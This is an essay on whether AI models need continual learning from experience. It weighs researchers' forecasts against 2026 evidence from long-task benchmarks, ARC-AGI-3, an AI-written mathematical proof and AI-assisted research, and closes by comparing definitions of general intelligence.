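By January 2026, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" during the year, according to Transformer. If "satisfying" means a general assistant whose weights keep improving from each user's work, the forecast does not appear to have come true, with less than four weeks of 2026 left. The nearest products either tidy a model's notes, like Anthropic's dreams, or update one set of weights for everyone, like Cursor's Composer. They fit better with Patel's December 2025 forecast that a company would probably release a partial version in 2026 and that human-level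 learning might take another five to ten years.

Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026) reports a later podcast in which Douglas said that he had been writing code line by line 18 months earlier, and that a model could now do one or two days' work by itself, like a junior member of the team.

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested that continual learning may be easier than it looks. In February 2026 he told Patel that it may not be necessary, because training and in-context learning might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would in any case get most of the way there. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, so that forecast comes due later than Douglas's.

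Patel asked Amodei about a video editor who spends six months learning an employer's preferences. Amodei replied that a model could look through earlier interviews, the history of edits and audience comments, and ask the staff questions. He pointed out that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel said programming was a special case because the code itself serves as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a model that reads the code picks up in its context what might take a new employee six months to learn.

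Amodei and Patel may both be right, but about different jobs. Where the work leaves a full written record, reading can replace a good deal of experience, but an editor's reasons for rejecting a clip may never be written down. The amount a model can read at once is also limited. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, whereas six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. Amodei considers longer contexts a matter of engineering, while Patel mentioned reports that models use very long contexts less well.

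In another interview that month, Amodei said that leaving out continual learning might make AI safer. An agent with fixed weights stays the same across many different situations, whereas one that learns could change in ways nobody had tested. He wondered whether countries could agree by treaty not to pursue continual learning, though he was sceptical that they would.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects the gap to close without a special solution. Transformer quotes him as saying that further scaling will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Better models with longer contexts and better tools would then behave as if they had learned, whether or not their weights changed. Lambert also worries that continual learning could let a company use rapid, personal feedback to shape its AI the way social media companies shape their feeds.

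Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, agreed with much of Patel's June essay but gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years sooner than Patel's estimate. He expected AI to speed up AI research before then, so a problem that looked seven years away would take much less time. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build a machine that has it.

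### Long tasks, unfamiliar games and a proof

Evidence on that disagreement has changed quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, on earlier tasks. METR estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

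A 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days, and a programmer would normally learn a good deal about the problem in that time. A model that succeeds must also use what it finds along the way, such as a test that fails for an unexpected reason, but it can keep this information in its context or notes. A model can therefore do work that takes a person several days without lasting changes to its weights.

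If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours, or about six months of work, in mid-2028, after a little more than five further doublings. But finishing a six-month project is different from having six months' experience. METR's measure concerns projects that can come with everything needed to complete them, however long they are, whereas Patel's editor becomes valuable through hundreds of short jobs for the same person.

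ARC-AGI-3 tests learning more directly. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. Later levels build on what they learned in earlier ones. The designers made the games unfamiliar, so memorised answers should help little. At launch in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games and that leading models scored below 1%.

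By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The software around the model made a difference of almost 30 points with the same weights. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

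These results show that a model with fixed weights can discover the rules of a new game and use them minutes later, which is strong evidence that it can do more than repeat what it learned in training. The test doesn't measure whether playing 50 games makes a model quicker at the 51st, or whether it would still know the rules of the first game a month later. A person would probably keep something from each game, but a model would start the next one with the same weights, so any benefit would have to come from saved notes.

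Mathematics is a test of whether models can go beyond existing knowledge. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that settles this problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. An operator is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, other than the part containing only zero. The part must also be closed, meaning that it includes its own limits. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator for which no such part exists.

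The proof shows that a frozen model can answer a question that specialists had failed to answer for decades. This makes it harder to argue that frozen models may learn an established subject but will fail at problems that require new ideas. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, makes a milder version of that argument, suggesting that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changes to the weights could form new ones. The proof doesn't settle whether the model formed new concepts or combined familiar ones in a new way. One short proof also doesn't show that a model could develop a whole subject over several years, with each idea making the next one easier.

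### Getting better at the hundredth case

Most tests give a model each task once and start afresh for the next, so they cannot detect a failure to improve. Suppose a fixed model has a 30% chance of error on each case. A new employee starts at 50%, but that chance falls by a fiftieth of its current value after each case. A test of one case would favour the model. From the 27th case onward, the employee is less likely to make a mistake, and after about 57 cases the employee has made fewer mistakes in total, on average. The last row of the table adds a model that is replaced by a better one after 50 cases.

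| Worker | Chance of a mistake, first case | Chance of a mistake, 100th case | Expected mistakes in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 30% | 30% | 30 |
| Employee who learns | 50% | 7% | 22 |
| Fixed model, replaced halfway | 30% | 10% | 20 |

The numbers are invented, but they show what a useful test would have to measure. The test would give a model a long series of related cases, with feedback, and compare its later results with its earlier ones. It would also have to run the model with and without its notes and give the same series to people new to the work.

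Existing tests cover parts of this. In the July 2026 comparison of eight methods, a written playbook helped an agent much more with short chains of email tasks than with long ones, and rewriting a prompt for a new subject undid the gains on an earlier one. These results are evidence that improvement through notes is unreliable, but the experiments used fairly small models, and stronger ones may write and use notes better.

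OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The estimates do not separate missing experience from other possible causes of the low figure, such as harder problems or poor access to tools. Serving code depends on a company's own systems, which an employee gets to know over months. But the agents lacked that kind of experience in both types of work, so it can explain the gap only if one type depends on it much more than the other. OpenAI's success rate also doubled in seven months, which better models and tools could explain without any agent learning on the job.

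Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this difficulty in reply to Patel. In June 2025, he thought something other than an inability to learn on the job held models back in most useful tasks. In programming, for example, he thought they became confused or managed their work badly. Learning might be the problem in Patel's podcast tasks, but he thought simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably solve it, though no company had made this easy to do.

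Greenblatt also disputed the idea that people learn on the job in a completely different way from models. In his view, people mostly notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models do this worse because they are less reliable at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. A person can infer a rule for other payments after a clerk corrects one, whereas Cursor needs large batches of user reactions before it sees any progress. Both weaknesses are matters of degree, so they could shrink gradually without a new kind of memory system.

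Patel reported one failure that is easier to trace to memory. Claude Code often undid an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the session summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz had seen the same problem and suggested writing the reason into the code as a comment. That should work when someone knows in advance which reasons will matter, though Mowshowitz had not tested it.

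### Learning between one model and the next

The last row of the table shows how AI products have mostly improved. Amodei told Patel that training lies somewhere between evolution and a person's learning, because a model acquires its skills from far more data than a lifetime provides but then keeps them. Although an individual model learns nothing that lasts, a company can collect examples of a mistake, train its next model to avoid it, and give that model to everyone.

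Models now take part in this cycle themselves. In September, Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude. The same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was becoming better at building its successors. He proposed slowing down so that safety work could keep up.

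These figures come from a company describing its own work, and they do not show that AI is about to solve continual learning. But they weaken Patel's objection to Kokotajlo, since models that cannot learn on the job already contribute substantially to AI research. Greenblatt had expected that AI would probably automate AI research fully before it could learn from experience as efficiently as the best people, because companies can make up for inefficient learning with huge amounts of data and computing, then copy the result.

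New model releases, like Cursor's shared updates, pass on lessons that many users share much better than private ones. A later model may handle invoices better but still have to read the clerk's rule about second signatures in a note.

According to Patel, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. Once models learn mainly from use, he expects companies to feel pressure to shorten such delays, because they would lose experience every month a model went without users. He also thinks customers would find it harder to change supplier, since leaving would be like dismissing an employee who had spent months getting to know the organisation.

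### Two meanings of general intelligence

One way to define general intelligence is by the range of things a system can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, and weights them equally. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, up from 27% for GPT-4. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

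A system that stored nothing but was perfect at everything else would score 90% if the ten results are added this way but zero if they are multiplied. The choice of formula determines whether lasting memory counts as one ability among several or as a requirement for all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead for this reason, and say that a system with 90% and no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They regard long context windows as compensating for the missing ability, not as a form of it.

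Both models and their total scores are now out of date. The zero for memory is harder to update, because a current model with saved notes might answer many questions about an earlier session, so a new score would depend on whether the testers counted the notes as part of the system.

Amodei's "country of geniuses" is also defined mainly by performance. It requires intellectual ability at the level of Nobel Prize winners and skill with the same computer tools people use. By this definition, lasting learning matters only if the work cannot be done well without it. Models have completed long software tasks and produced new proofs, which suggests that much of the work can be done well without it. In February 2026 Amodei said AI had clearly not reached this level, but he did not think that learning on the job was necessarily what it lacked.

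The other way is to define general intelligence by the ability to learn. On this view, a person who has never seen an invoice is generally intelligent because they could learn to handle invoices well. Richard Sutton, who told Sequoia Capital that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, treats learning from experience as central to intelligence, and so does Park's definition of AGI. Premise 4 is then close to true by definition, at least for learning that lasts, and no score on a test of separate tasks can refute it. To meet the definition, a model would have to start an unfamiliar job, improve with practice and keep the improvement. The definition does not require the change to be in the weights, or the system to have two parts.

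Patel's definition combines the two. He counts AI as AGI if it can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which is a standard of performance, but he believes most jobs require learning. That belief could be wrong. If models with notes and regular new releases took over whole jobs, including those of editors who know their employer's taste, they would meet his standard without learning as people do.

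Patel also admits that his standard has moved. In 2020, he would have been certain that a model as capable as Google's Gemini 3, released in 2025, could automate half of knowledge work. He expects his standard to move again by 2030. He thinks AI companies will by then have made significant progress on continual learning and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but he will still be able to name something else AI needs before it can do every job.
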